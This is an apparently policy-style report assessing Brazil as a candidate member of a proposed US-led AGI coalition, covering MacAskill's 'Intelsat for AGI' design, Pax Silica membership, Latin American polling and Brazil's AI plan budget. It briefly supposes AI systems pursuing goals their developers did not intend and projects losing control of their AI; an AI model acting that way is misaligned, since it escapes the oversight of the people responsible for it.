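# Brazil as a prospective member of an allied AGI coalition

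## What an allied AGI coalition would be and where Brazil stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. In an allied AGI coalition, the United States and other democracies would build such a system together and govern it under a treaty. As of December 2026, such a coalition has been proposed but does not exist. Governments do belong to a looser US-led grouping, Pax Silica, through which they try to secure the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI depends on. Brazil is not among the founders named in the most detailed coalition proposal or the known signatories of Pax Silica.

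That proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill. It defines AGI as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, leaves cost out of its definition and requires a system to match the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The choice of definition would have legal consequences, because members of the interim treaty MacAskill drafted would have to replace it within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that came sooner. He would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived.

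### Why governments might share the work

MacAskill's argument rests on the possibility that once AI systems can do AI research, progress might accelerate sharply (an "intelligence explosion") and end in superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person. In the Forethought note, he says most of the gain from a joint project would come from two things. The project would have a monopoly on building AGI, at least for a short time, so the builders could slow down or pause without a competitor overtaking them. It would also act as a check on the leading country, which might otherwise become a dictatorship that controls superintelligence.

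He compares the joint project with three alternatives. Compared with a project run by the US government alone, it would limit what any single country could do with the technology. He also thinks it would be more legitimate, would more probably come with a formal agreement to share benefits, and might pool enough resources to open a larger lead over competitors. But it would also be more bureaucratic, and a slow or incompetent project could fall behind or lose control of the AI it was building. Each additional government with access would also make secrets harder to keep.

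The second alternative is regulated development by private companies, which build the most advanced AI today. A joint project would make a monopoly more likely. MacAskill counts this as a benefit because a monopoly reduces racing and leaves time to deal with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Governments might also guard the models better against theft. But a monopoly may slow innovation, and it concentrates power, which is one of MacAskill's main hesitations about a joint project.

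MacAskill concedes that a project under the United Nations would be more legitimate than the coalition and more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict. He still prefers the coalition because he thinks it is more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, and less dependent on concessions to authoritarian governments.

All of this is reasoned judgement, not based on measurement, and MacAskill calls his own preference tentative. He considers the coalition more feasible than a UN project but less legitimate. Including Brazil, a populous democracy from the Global South, might narrow the gap in legitimacy without giving a seat to an authoritarian state. It would also add another government to a project whose main weaknesses are slow decisions and leaks.

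### The "Intelsat for AGI" design

MacAskill takes his model from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. In 1964 the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own and run a global satellite communications system together. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system, and other firms competed for contracts to build it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent.

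According to the earlier Forethought report, the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but chose to share it largely to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union. Yet American negotiators preferred to settle terms with a small group first because it was faster, and expected developing countries to accept them easily afterwards. Many developing countries did join. The permanent agreements of 1973 then reduced American influence considerably, as the United States had expected.

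MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the analogy is loose. AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses, and governments have been less involved in developing it than they were in developing satellites. The United States also depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites in the 1960s, and this dependence influences the list of founders.

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips, which gives them hard power over anyone who wants to build AGI. MacAskill leaves out China because he presumes that Washington would not accept it as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip industry,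 to make China more likely to take part. In the Forethought note he admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but he argues that nothing broader may be feasible and that the alternative is a single country making all the decisions.

Brazil meets neither criterion. It is outside the Five Eyes, and no Brazilian firm has a role in advanced chipmaking comparable to that of Dutch or Japanese firms. That leaves the other positions in the design, which the table lists alongside the founders'. In the table, *model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model; anyone who copies them has the model. The draft treaty defines *frontier training* as training a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The project could change this threshold as the technology changed.

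| Class | Who | Duties | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding member | The nine states above | Invest in the project; do no frontier training without its approval and oversight | Reserved equity and votes; project data centres at home; a part of the encrypted model weights; access to kill switches in the data centres; all the benefits of other members |
| Non-founding member | Any other country that buys equity; large companies may also buy in | The same limits on training; contribute money, goods or services | Profit in proportion to investment; votes, for countries only; the right to buy frontier chips; all the benefits of a non-member in good standing |
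| Non-member in good standing | A country that stays outside and keeps the rules | Verifiably refrain from unapproved frontier training; make no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | A share of profits; paid access to some models; trade in AI products; a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty; a fair share of newly valuable resources |

A country outside all three classes would lose AI-related trade with the project and its members.

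Brazil would not need to argue for admission, because the draft treaty invites every other country, including China, to join as a non-founding member. Rejecting a candidate that was willing to pay and to obey the rules would count as a major decision, which requires a supermajority. Brazil's harder problem would be that non-founders have fewer protections than founders. MacAskill splits the model weights among the founders and gives each founder's leadership access to the kill switches so that the United States cannot take over the data centres once AGI exists. A non-founder would have votes but neither of those safeguards. It would have to rely on the other eight founders to restrain the United States, which would hold a majority of the votes on ordinary matters. A state with one per cent of the investment or less would have no seat on the governing board.

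Staying outside the coalition would also have drawbacks. The draft treaty lists buying frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100, an AI data-centre chip first sold in 2022, among the benefits members receive beyond those offered to outsiders. Taken literally, this means that Brazil, as an outsider in good standing, could rent access to the project's models but could not buy the hardware to run a large AI programme of its own. The project would also decide, again by supermajority, whether Brazil was still in good standing.

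MacAskill's priorities explain why his design gives outsiders goods more readily than influence. His list of what a project should achieve begins with political feasibility and does not include representation. He wants non-participating countries to benefit mainly so that they have less reason to steal weights, cut corners on safety or race, and he adds in passing that sharing is fairer. Large states of the Global South tend to ask for a voice in the decisions of international bodies, but this design gives outsiders little say.

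The proposal has no official standing. MacAskill presents it as work in progress from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. This report uses it because its duties and benefits are precise enough to test a candidate against.

Brazil's position would be different under other designs. According to the 2025 Forethought report, scholars more often use the Manhattan Project or CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund together, as a model. A "CERN for AI" would be a jointly owned public research laboratory, and in some versions middle powers would build it without the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar object that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, which fit neither a weapons programme nor a physics laboratory. MacAskill also mentions an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft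 maker, but mainly as a threat. Democracies that the United States had excluded could start their own programme to improve their bargaining position. In a project without the United States, close ties to American intelligence agencies would no longer be a reason to choose a country as a founder, and Brazil's chances would depend more on what it could pay for or supply.

### Pax Silica, the nearest existing club

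Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships along the whole AI supply chain: minerals refining, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing, logistics, data networks, software and "frontier foundation models" (the most capable general-purpose AI models). It also discusses reducing excessive dependencies, protecting sensitive technology and giving trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and it relies on private industry to do the building. It does not provide for a joint laboratory, shared equity, votes or limits on training, so Pax Silica does not build AGI and has no mandate to do so.

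Pax Silica's outlook on restricting AI is the opposite of MacAskill's. At a second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate joint statement on AI opportunity. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) lists its commitments, including pro-innovation regulation and wider access to computing. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Helberg telling the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The kind of AGI coalition MacAskill describes would impose the heaviest restriction yet on AI developers, a ban on frontier training outside the project. Pax Silica's growth is therefore poor evidence that such a coalition is coming, though it is better evidence of which governments Washington is ready to treat as technology partners.

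The Declaration grew quickly, from seven signatories at its launch to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, another Washington think tank. Other counts differ by a few, partly because observers disagree over whether to include Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean supports the initiative but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in whom it admits, with Canada and Mexico left out. He also finds few tangible results so far.

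In November 2026 a smaller group of ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The ten were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and they resolved to set up working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence". According to a footnote, some participants use the phrase simply to mean artificial intelligence. No Latin American state signed, but India's signature matters for Brazil's case. India is a large Global South democracy and, like Brazil, a founder of BRICS, the grouping of emerging economies that also includes China and Russia, so BRICS membership evidently does not disqualify a state from joining the smaller group.

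### Which Latin American states have signed

The reports do not fully agree, and one source of confusion is that a government could sign the Declaration, the June statement on AI opportunity, or both. A text before Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, for example, treats the Argentine ambassador's signature on the June statement as the country's accession to Pax Silica.

The evidence is strong for four countries. *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), in Jewish Insider, reports that Helberg announced at the June summit that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama would sign that week. *Proyecto de Declaración* (Giudici, Arabia and colleagues, 2026), a draft resolution by Argentine deputies, later confirmed this for Argentina and Chile, listing both among 23 signatories of the Declaration itself. The National's membership list includes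 Argentina and Costa Rica but not Chile or Panama. Panama is also the site of Pax Pass, a pilot project to speed AI-related cargo through ports and customs.

El Salvador is probably the fifth Latin American signatory. Dinero, a Salvadoran outlet, reported that the country's ambassador in Washington, Milena Mayorga, had announced that it had joined, but the report does not make clear which text she meant. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department identified ten new countries that week, while Helberg's announcement covered only eight countries and the European Commission. Public lists that draw on the department's summary of the summit add both El Salvador and Paraguay. Four Latin American signatories are therefore established, and six are likely if these two are counted. Brazil appears on none of these lists.

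### Brazil as a candidate

Brazil is Latin America's most populous country, with about 213 million people, and its largest economy, with an annual output of just over two trillion US dollars. It is a federal presidential republic. The armed forces ruled from 1964 to 1985, the present constitution dates from 1988, and voters have elected presidents directly since 1989. Analysts often describe its foreign policy as *active non-alignment*, which means dealing with rival powers issue by issue without joining a bloc led by any of them. The Chileans Carlos Fortín, Jorge Heine and Carlos Ominami developed the idea around 2020 as advice to Latin American governments under pressure from both Washington and Beijing. Unlike neutrality, it involves taking sides on particular issues according to the country's own interests, while bargaining with both powers.

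Brazil recently stayed out of a US-led group, although its motive is open to dispute. In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an agreement against drug trafficking with military officials from 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, describes those countries as ideologically aligned with the Trump administration and notes that Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, all with left-wing leaders, took no part. All six established or likely Latin American signatories of Pax Silica joined the March agreement. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico are the region's three most populous countries, and none is a known signatory of Pax Silica. The overlap suggests that political closeness to Washington has counted for at least as much as economic weight in deciding who joins. If so, Brazil's absence from Pax Silica is weak evidence of what it could bring to a coalition,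 and a change of government in either country might end that absence.

An AGI coalition's trade rules could conflict with Brazil's policy of active non-alignment. Members would have to stop AI-related trade with countries not in good standing, and the Forethought note, in discussing chip supplies, names China and Russia as countries that might not be. In that case, joining would force Brazil to take a side, which its policy is meant to avoid. Most of that difficulty would disappear if China accepted MacAskill's invitation to join, or stayed outside in good standing.

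Anyone judging Brazil's candidacy can take the questions in this order:

1. Would Brazil's membership make the coalition more legitimate in the eyes of Latin American governments and publics, or would its neighbours deny that Brazil speaks for them?
2. What could Brazil contribute in money, computing, energy, research and data, given that it has no hold over the chip supply chain?
3. What would it ask for in return, and could a project with a built-in American majority grant it?
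4. Would Brazilian courts accept the coalition's authority over technology in use on Brazilian territory?
5. Do Brazil's ties to China, including Chinese suppliers and the rival AI organization in Shanghai, endanger the project's secrets or its trade rules?
6. Has Brazil paid its share and kept to the rules in comparable international projects?
7. Would Washington invite Brazil, and would Brasília accept?
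8. If both governments were willing, which class of membership and what share of the votes and safeguards would suit Brazil and the founders?

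## How much legitimacy Brazil could add in Latin America

MacAskill ranks the coalition as more legitimate than a purely American project but less legitimate than a UN one. How much Brazil's entry would add depends on what legitimacy means and whose opinion counts.

### What legitimacy means here

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An international body has *normative* legitimacy if, by some stated moral standard, it has the right to decide. It has *sociological* legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. A coalition could meet a demanding moral standard even if most Latin Americans resented it, or win over the region's governments while treating their citizens badly.

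Buchanan and Keohane's moral standard first requires an international body to have the continuing consent of democratic states. The body must also avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide, and keep to its own rules and stated goals. Outsiders must have enough information to check its work and contest it. By this standard, Brazil's entry would be a limited gain, because it would add the consent of a large democracy but would not by itself make the project more open or better run.

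The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. Decisions have *input* legitimacy when the people they affect have a proper part in making them, and *output* legitimacy when they solve problems people care about. MacAskill is concerned with input legitimacy when he reserves seats on the governing board for countries and keeps corporate shareholders off it, which the Forethought note says would make the project more legitimate. Brazil's membership would also add mainly input legitimacy. Latin Americans would judge the results by whether the coalition's AI was safe, affordable and open to them, and Brazil could affect that only if it had some influence over decisions.

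Brazil's membership might add very little legitimacy if Brazil had no influence over the coalition. Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, an essay by a Brazilian digital-rights organization about the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, distinguishes being included for visibility from being invited to shape the agenda. It repeats an activist's remark there that an invitation to pose in the living room is worthless if others make the decisions in the kitchen. The organization wants open consultation while organizers are still setting the agenda, and a written account of which contributions they accepted or rejected, and why. By these criteria, Brazil would be included only for visibility if it joined after the founders had settled the treaty.

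Sociological legitimacy also depends on the audience. Governments decide whether to sign and enforce a treaty. The public seldom follows such treaties closely, but it elects governments and can punish them. Academics, officials and activists influence both. These groups currently seem to disagree in Latin America.

### The argument in four premises

The case for admitting Brazil on grounds of legitimacy needs four premises:

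1. Without a major member from the region, many Latin Americans would distrust the coalition.
2. Brazil's entry would reduce that distrust.
3. No state that is easier to recruit would reduce it as much.
4. The added legitimacy would have practical value, for example by making governments more willing to comply with limits on training.

If any of them failed, the case would be weaker. For example, if Chile could reassure the region equally well, the founders would have no reason based on regional legitimacy to choose Brazil, a more difficult partner.

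### Distrust without a regional member

No published poll appears to have asked Latin Americans about an AGI coalition. The nearest evidence is in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the polling organization Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025, an average of about 1,200 per country. In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, interviewers asked nationally representative samples face to face how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table gives the percentage with a lot of trust or some trust, followed by the percentage with not too much trust or none. The rest were unsure or did not answer.

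| Trust / distrust in | Argentina | Brazil | Mexico | Median of 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 / 41 | 35 / 45 | 24 / 60 | 37 / 48 |
| China | 39 / 37 | 32 / 46 | 38 / 44 | 27 / 60 |
| European Union | 31 / 35 | 26 / 48 | 35 / 41 | 53 / 34 |
| Own country | 33 / 43 | 36 / 45 | 50 / 37 | 55 / 32 |

More people distrust the United States than trust it in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and in Mexico the gap is 36 points. A project with a built-in American majority would therefore start at a disadvantage with these publics. European founders such as Germany and the Netherlands might not reassure them much either, because trust in the EU, which is high elsewhere, is low in these countries. Mexicans clearly trust China more than they trust the United States. In Argentina and Brazil, trust in the two powers differs by only three or four points, which is too little to support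 a conclusion.

Even so, the figures do not show that a missing regional member causes the distrust. Argentines and Brazilians are just as sceptical of their own governments, which suggests a general doubt that anyone can regulate AI well. Many people also had little to base an opinion on. Only 22 per cent of Brazilians had heard or read a lot about AI, and 30 per cent had heard nothing. The figures were similar in Argentina and Mexico. A third of Argentines were unsure about the EU. Such loosely held opinions could change quickly once a coalition was in the news.

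Trust in the United States also varies with people's politics. Poushter and colleagues found that 44 per cent of Brazilians on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 25 per cent on the left. In Argentina the figures were 40 and 26 per cent, while in Mexico the survey found no statistically significant gap. So in Brazil and Argentina the coalition would have the most difficulty winning trust on the left and, to a lesser degree, in the centre.

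Governments have been much more willing to work with Washington than public opinion in these countries might suggest. According to RANE, the signatories of the March 2026 security agreement included Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and the Dominican Republic, as well as the countries that later joined Pax Silica. This shows that many Latin American governments do not wait for Brazil before signing agreements drafted by the United States, although an agreement against drug trafficking is easier to accept than a ban on training AI.

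The first premise therefore holds better for publics than for governments, and best for Mexico and the Argentine and Brazilian left. It would also become more plausible if governments changed, since much of the current cooperation depends on sympathy between right-wing leaders and the Trump administration.

### Whether Brazil's entry would change minds

Brazil has a little under a third of the population of Latin America and the Caribbean and a similar share of its output. In South America, it accounts for about half of both. Its membership would make the coalition more representative, since nearly one in three people in the region would have a government inside it. For the second premise to hold, the other two-thirds would also have to regard the coalition as more legitimate because Brazil had joined.

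Scholars have long doubted that Brazil has that kind of standing among its neighbours, though its diplomats have long hoped for it. Malamud (2011), in *A Leader Without Followers*, argued that because of regional rivalry and a relative lack of resources, Brazil would establish itself as a middle-ranking global power before its neighbours accepted it as a leader. The conference version, Malamud (2010), defines leadership as the capacity to get other states to adopt the leader's goals as their own, and tests Brazil's leadership on four occasions when it asked for regional support.

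Brazil failed on three of the four. It sought a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but Argentina and Mexico helped lead the group of states opposed to any new permanent seats. In 2005 it ran a candidate to head the World Trade Organization, but Uruguay, a partner in the Mercosur trade bloc, also ran one, with Argentina's support. Brazil's candidate was eliminated in the first round, while Uruguay's reached the last. A few months later, a Colombian backed by the United States and Mexico defeated Brazil's candidate for president of the Inter-American Development Bank, thanks to votes from Central American and Caribbean countries.

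The exception was Haiti, where Brazil led the UN's stabilization mission from 2004 and worked closely with Chile to keep it going. Brazil also tried to reduce opposition to the mission from Mexico, Venezuela and the Caribbean states. Malamud considers this the one case in which the region effectively recognized Brazil as a leader, and says it showed that Brazil could legitimize a military intervention in the eyes of its neighbours.

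Haiti is the closest of the four cases to an AGI coalition. In the other three, Brazil wanted a seat or a post for itself that its neighbours either wanted too or did not want it to have. In Haiti, it lent its name, troops and diplomatic effort to a project that others had an interest in, which is roughly what a coalition would ask of it. But the Haiti mission had a UN mandate and other South American participants, while an AGI coalition would have no UN mandate and Brazil might be the only South American member.

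Malamud attributes the failures partly to money. Brazil had the region's largest economy, but income per person was higher in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, so a Brazilian government could hardly persuade voters to subsidize its neighbours. Brazilian lending had also caused resentment. In 2008 Ecuador expelled the managers of a Brazilian engineering firm and refused to repay a loan of 243 million dollars from Brazil's development bank for a power plant that Ecuador said was defective. Brazil recalled its ambassador. Ecuador later agreed to make the next payment, but the dispute showed the Brazilian government that some neighbours had begun to see Brazil as an imperial power. If Brazil joined the coalition and gained data centres and privileged access to AI models, its neighbours could become similarly suspicious.

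Later events count both for and against this argument. Brazilians have since won both posts that Brazil lost in 2005. Roberto Azevêdo defeated a Mexican in the final round to become head of the World Trade Organization in 2013, and Ilan Goldfajn became president of the development bank in 2022 after Argentina withdrew its candidate and backed him. So Brazil can win regional support for a particular purpose. Brazil was also partly responsible for the decline in its influence. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who governed from 1995 to 2010, had some success in getting South American governments to cooperate under Brazilian guidance, but their successors on both left and right made much less effort.

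After Lula returned to office in 2023, the follow-up article *How to Stay a Leader Without Followers* examined the first year of his new term and concluded that Brazil was still a leader without followers and would remain one unless it changed its strategy. To gain followers, Brazil would have to provide concrete benefits to those it hoped to lead and defend collective positions even when they annoyed individual partners. Specialists elsewhere in the region seem to broadly agree. *Leadership and regionalisms in Latin American international relations*, which draws on a survey of more than fifty Latin American scholars, treats Brazil's loss of leadership as a fact and explains why it happened.

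Ordinary people have been more favourable to Brazil's claims, at least in the smaller countries. The Americas and the World, a survey project run by universities in seven Latin American countries, interviewed more than 10,000 people around 2014 and asked which two countries should represent Latin America on the Security Council. Brazil came first overall, ahead of Argentina and Chile. But Argentines and Mexicans preferred their own countries, and more than three-quarters of Mexicans chose Mexico. Only 4 per cent of Brazilians described themselves first as Latin American, compared with an average of 43 per cent across the seven countries. The survey is more than a decade old, and Brazil has since had a deep recession, an impeachment and two sharp changes of political direction. Still, the results suggest that Brazil's membership would add most legitimacy in countries that do not see themselves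 as its rivals, and least in Argentina and Mexico.

Brazil's neighbours recently had a chance to follow it on critical minerals, a matter close to AI. *Brasil busca unir vizinhos diante da ofensiva dos EUA por minerais* (Queiroz, 2026) describes an agreement between Brazil's ministry of mines and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, to work out how the Mercosur countries and Chile could combine their reserves, technology and processing capacity so that more of the industry stays in the region. Consultants will map the reserves, estimate world demand up to 2050 and propose a first list of joint projects. The budget is at most 120,000 dollars because the agreement pays only for a study.

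Several of the governments that Brazil wants to bring together had already made arrangements with the United States. LatinNews' *Argentina and Paraguay, among others, sign US critical minerals deals* (2026) reports a round of signings in Washington in February. Queiroz adds that Chile signed a memorandum with Washington in April and that Colombia's new government reached an understanding with it in September. Peru had signed in 2024. Other South American countries have also organized without Brazil. According to LatinNews' *Chile, Argentina, Bolivia, and Peru team up on strategic minerals* (2026), ministers and senior officials from those four countries issued a joint declaration in Santiago shortly before Queiroz's report appeared, promising technical cooperation and presenting the region as a reliable supplier to world markets.

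Brazil's neighbours did not wait for a common position when Brazil proposed one. The United States offered finance and purchase contracts, while Brazil offered a study. This does not amount to a rejection, since nobody has refused to take part in the CAF study and a government can cooperate with both Brazil and the United States, as Chile may do. Queiroz also warns against attributing the American deals to ideology alone, because Washington pursued them under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

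The evidence supports a modest version of the second premise. Brazil's neighbours would not sign just because it had, but its presence could make the coalition easier to defend in smaller countries and among people who suspect it is an American project. Legislators elsewhere in Latin America judged Lula and his successor, Dilma Rousseff, more by ideology than by policy, which implies that Brazil's ability to reassure sceptics would depend on who governed it. A left-wing president would have more credibility than a right-wing one in vouching for the coalition to the people most inclined to distrust it.

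### Easier members

The founders already have willing Latin American partners. If all six Latin American countries that have signed Pax Silica or are likely to sign it joined the coalition, it would have members from both South and Central America without a long negotiation with Brazil. Together they have about 90 million people, well under half of Brazil's population. But Argentina and Mexico have resisted for decades any single country's claim to speak for the region, and several small members might do more to counter that complaint than one large one.

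Argentina is the largest of the six, and its accession is already disputed at home. One draft resolution before its Chamber of Deputies would require the government to explain the accession within thirty working days and hand over a full copy of what it signed. Another text before the chamber praises the accession as a step towards greater technological sovereignty. Brazil's congress would certainly have similar disagreements. An ambassador's signature is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy in the country at large. Argentina might also withdraw if the opposition deputies' party won the next election.

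Chile may be the strongest of the easier candidates. It takes part in both Brazil's regional initiative and the American one, and it has fewer rivals than Brazil, Argentina or Mexico. In the survey of the seven countries, it was the third choice to represent the region. Chile would suit a coalition that mainly wanted a respected member few neighbours would object to, but with about 20 million people, it would do little to make the coalition representative.

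Mexico, with about 130 million people, is the only other Latin American state of comparable weight. Its public is the most hostile of the three in the Pew survey to American regulation of AI, so its membership might persuade sceptics even more effectively than Brazil's. But nothing suggests that Mexico would be easier to recruit, and in South America it would face the same doubts as Brazil about its right to speak for others. India's membership of the inner group of Pax Silica may help the founders answer the charge that they ignore the Global South, but it does not give Latin Americans a government in the group that they elect.

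The third premise looks weak for the governments now in office, because Chile and Argentina could probably provide most of the reassurance they need. It is stronger for publics and for the governments that have stayed out.

### Consent from a state that could have refused

One reason for preferring Brazil has nothing to do with size. A signature tells an observer something about an agreement only if the state would have been less likely to sign a bad one. Suppose that a Peruvian voter initially gives a probability *p* that the coalition's terms are fair to the region. A state would sign fair terms with probability *a* and unfair terms with probability *b*. Once it has signed, the voter should believe that the terms are fair with probability

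*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

As an invented example, suppose *p*, the voter's initial confidence that the terms are fair, is 50 per cent. A government close to Washington signs fair terms 95 per cent of the time and unfair ones 90 per cent of the time, so its signature raises the voter's confidence only to 51 per cent. A more independent government signs fair terms half the time and unfair ones 10 per cent of the time, so its signature raises the voter's confidence to 83 per cent.

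The objection is that the founders would be relying on the state that is hardest to win. In the same example, the friendly government would sign in about 92 per cent of cases overall and the independent one in only 30 per cent. A public refusal would also do damage, because the same voter would infer that the terms were probably unfair. Offering fair terms would raise the independent government's probability of signing from 30 to 50 per cent, but raising it further would require inducements or pressure. If Washington obtained Brazil's signature by lifting a tariff or threatening a new one, observers would have less reason to take it as a judgement on the coalition.

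Buchanan and Keohane raise a similar normative problem. When strong states make the consequences of refusal too severe, a weaker state's consent may not be voluntary enough to confer much legitimacy. The threat of losing AI-related trade would put this kind of pressure on Brazil, though less if it could stay outside in good standing. If the coalition treated such outsiders better, Brazil's decision to join would confer more legitimacy, but Brazil would have less reason to join.

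The argument from independence also depends on the neighbours trusting Brazil's motives. If Brazil resisted for a year and then signed in return for privileges of its own, Paraguayans and Ecuadorians could conclude that the terms were good for Brazil, but they would still have to ask whether their own countries would benefit.

### What the added legitimacy would be worth

The most obvious practical benefit of legitimacy is compliance with the training limit, but there is little compliance to gain in Latin America in the near term. The draft treaty's threshold applies to models far larger than any a Latin American developer is known to have trained, so a government there could accept the limit and give up almost nothing, whatever it thought of the coalition. Few Latin American states could steal model weights or join a race to build AGI either.

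The coalition would need Latin America's cooperation mainly to enforce its rules. A foreign developer shut out of coalition countries might look for a site with cheap electricity and a tolerant government, so inspectors would need access to large data centres wherever they were. Customs officers would have to stop restricted chips from passing through their ports. If the coalition's trade restrictions applied to China, they would be costly for South American countries, several of which sell more to China than to the United States. These measures are expensive or unpopular, and a government would find them easier to defend if its voters considered the coalition legitimate.

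Whether legitimacy produces such cooperation is less certain. *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries about seven international bodies. Respondents received different descriptions of how a body worked and what it achieved, and both kinds of information affected how legitimate they considered it. This supports Scharpf's division between procedure and results, and makes it plausible that news of Brazil's admission, which is information about procedure, would change how legitimate some people consider the coalition. But the experiment measured beliefs, not whether governments complied, and it did not test the entry of one influential neighbour.

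Legitimacy may matter less than its advocates suppose, since many developing countries joined the satellite network Intelsat on terms that others had drafted. Latin American governments might do the same with AGI if access was valuable and the terms were acceptable. But joining Intelsat did not require countries to let in inspectors or cut off trade with a major customer.

The fourth premise is therefore weak for training limits but stronger for inspection, trade restrictions, and keeping governments in the coalition after elections. Legitimacy would be most valuable for the last of these. A government that joined because its president liked the American president could leave when either lost office, but broad public acceptance would make leaving harder to justify.

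### How a gain would show

Before deciding whether to invite Brazil, the founders could commission a survey experiment in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Respondents would all read the same account of the coalition, except for its membership. One group would read that it had no Latin American member, another that Chile and Argentina had joined, and a third that Brazil had. All would then say whether the coalition had the right to set limits on AI and whether their own government should accept those limits. If 35 per cent accepted the coalition's authority without Brazil, pollsters would need about 1,500 people per group in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent. A clear difference between the Brazil group and the Chile and Argentina group would support the third premise as well as the second.

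After an actual accession, a pollster could repeat Pew's question and compare the change in Brazil's neighbours with the change in similar countries outside the region, to avoid crediting Brazil with a worldwide shift in opinion. The behaviour of governments would be better evidence still. The most informative observations would be:

- Mexico, or another government not aligned with Washington, joins or accepts the limits as an outsider in good standing, and refers to Brazil's membership in explaining why.
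- Governments that had signed only political declarations write the training limits into domestic law and admit inspectors.
- A member stays in after an election brings its opposition to power.
- Neighbours bring complaints and proposals to the coalition through Brazil, which would show that they regard it as some kind of representative.

New signatures from governments that were already in Pax Silica would be weak evidence that Brazil had added legitimacy, because those governments were willing to work with Washington before Brazil was involved. If Argentina or Mexico responded to Brazil's admission by demanding an equal seat, that would show that they valued membership but did not accept Brazil's as a substitute for their own. If trust in the coalition rose only in Brazil, the founders would have gained the consent of one large democracy but not of the region.

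## What Brazil's national AI plan would let it contribute

Besides legitimacy, the founders would want to know what money, equipment, energy and skills Brazil could contribute. The government's fullest account of what it intends to build is the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), the national AI plan for 2024 to 2028. The government designed the plan to make Brazil less dependent on foreign technology and did not have an AGI coalition in mind, so much of what the plan funds would be of little use to one.

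### The plan and its money

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinates the plan. It drew the plan up in six workshops, with 300 participants and 117 institutions represented, according to Valadares's presentation to the Senate, *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. An advisory council on science considered the proposal on 29 July 2024, and President Lula received it at a national conference the next day. Its aims include large-scale training for workers and advanced Portuguese language models trained on Brazilian data, according to *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024) by the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia. The final version appeared in June 2025. *Final Version* (2025), a notice from Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC), puts the plan's cost at R$23 billion through 2028, or about 4.5 billion US dollars at the August 2026 exchange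 rate, and lists owning one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers as an aim.

The 2024 proposal divided the money among five lines of action and a separate group of quick projects.

| Line of action | R$ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and development of AI | 5.79 | 25% |
| Diffusion, education and training | 1.15 | 5% |
| AI for better public services | 1.76 | 8% |
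| AI for business innovation | 13.79 | 60% |
| Support for regulation and governance | 0.10 | under 1% |
| Immediate-impact projects | 0.44 | 2% |
| Total | 23.03 | 100% |

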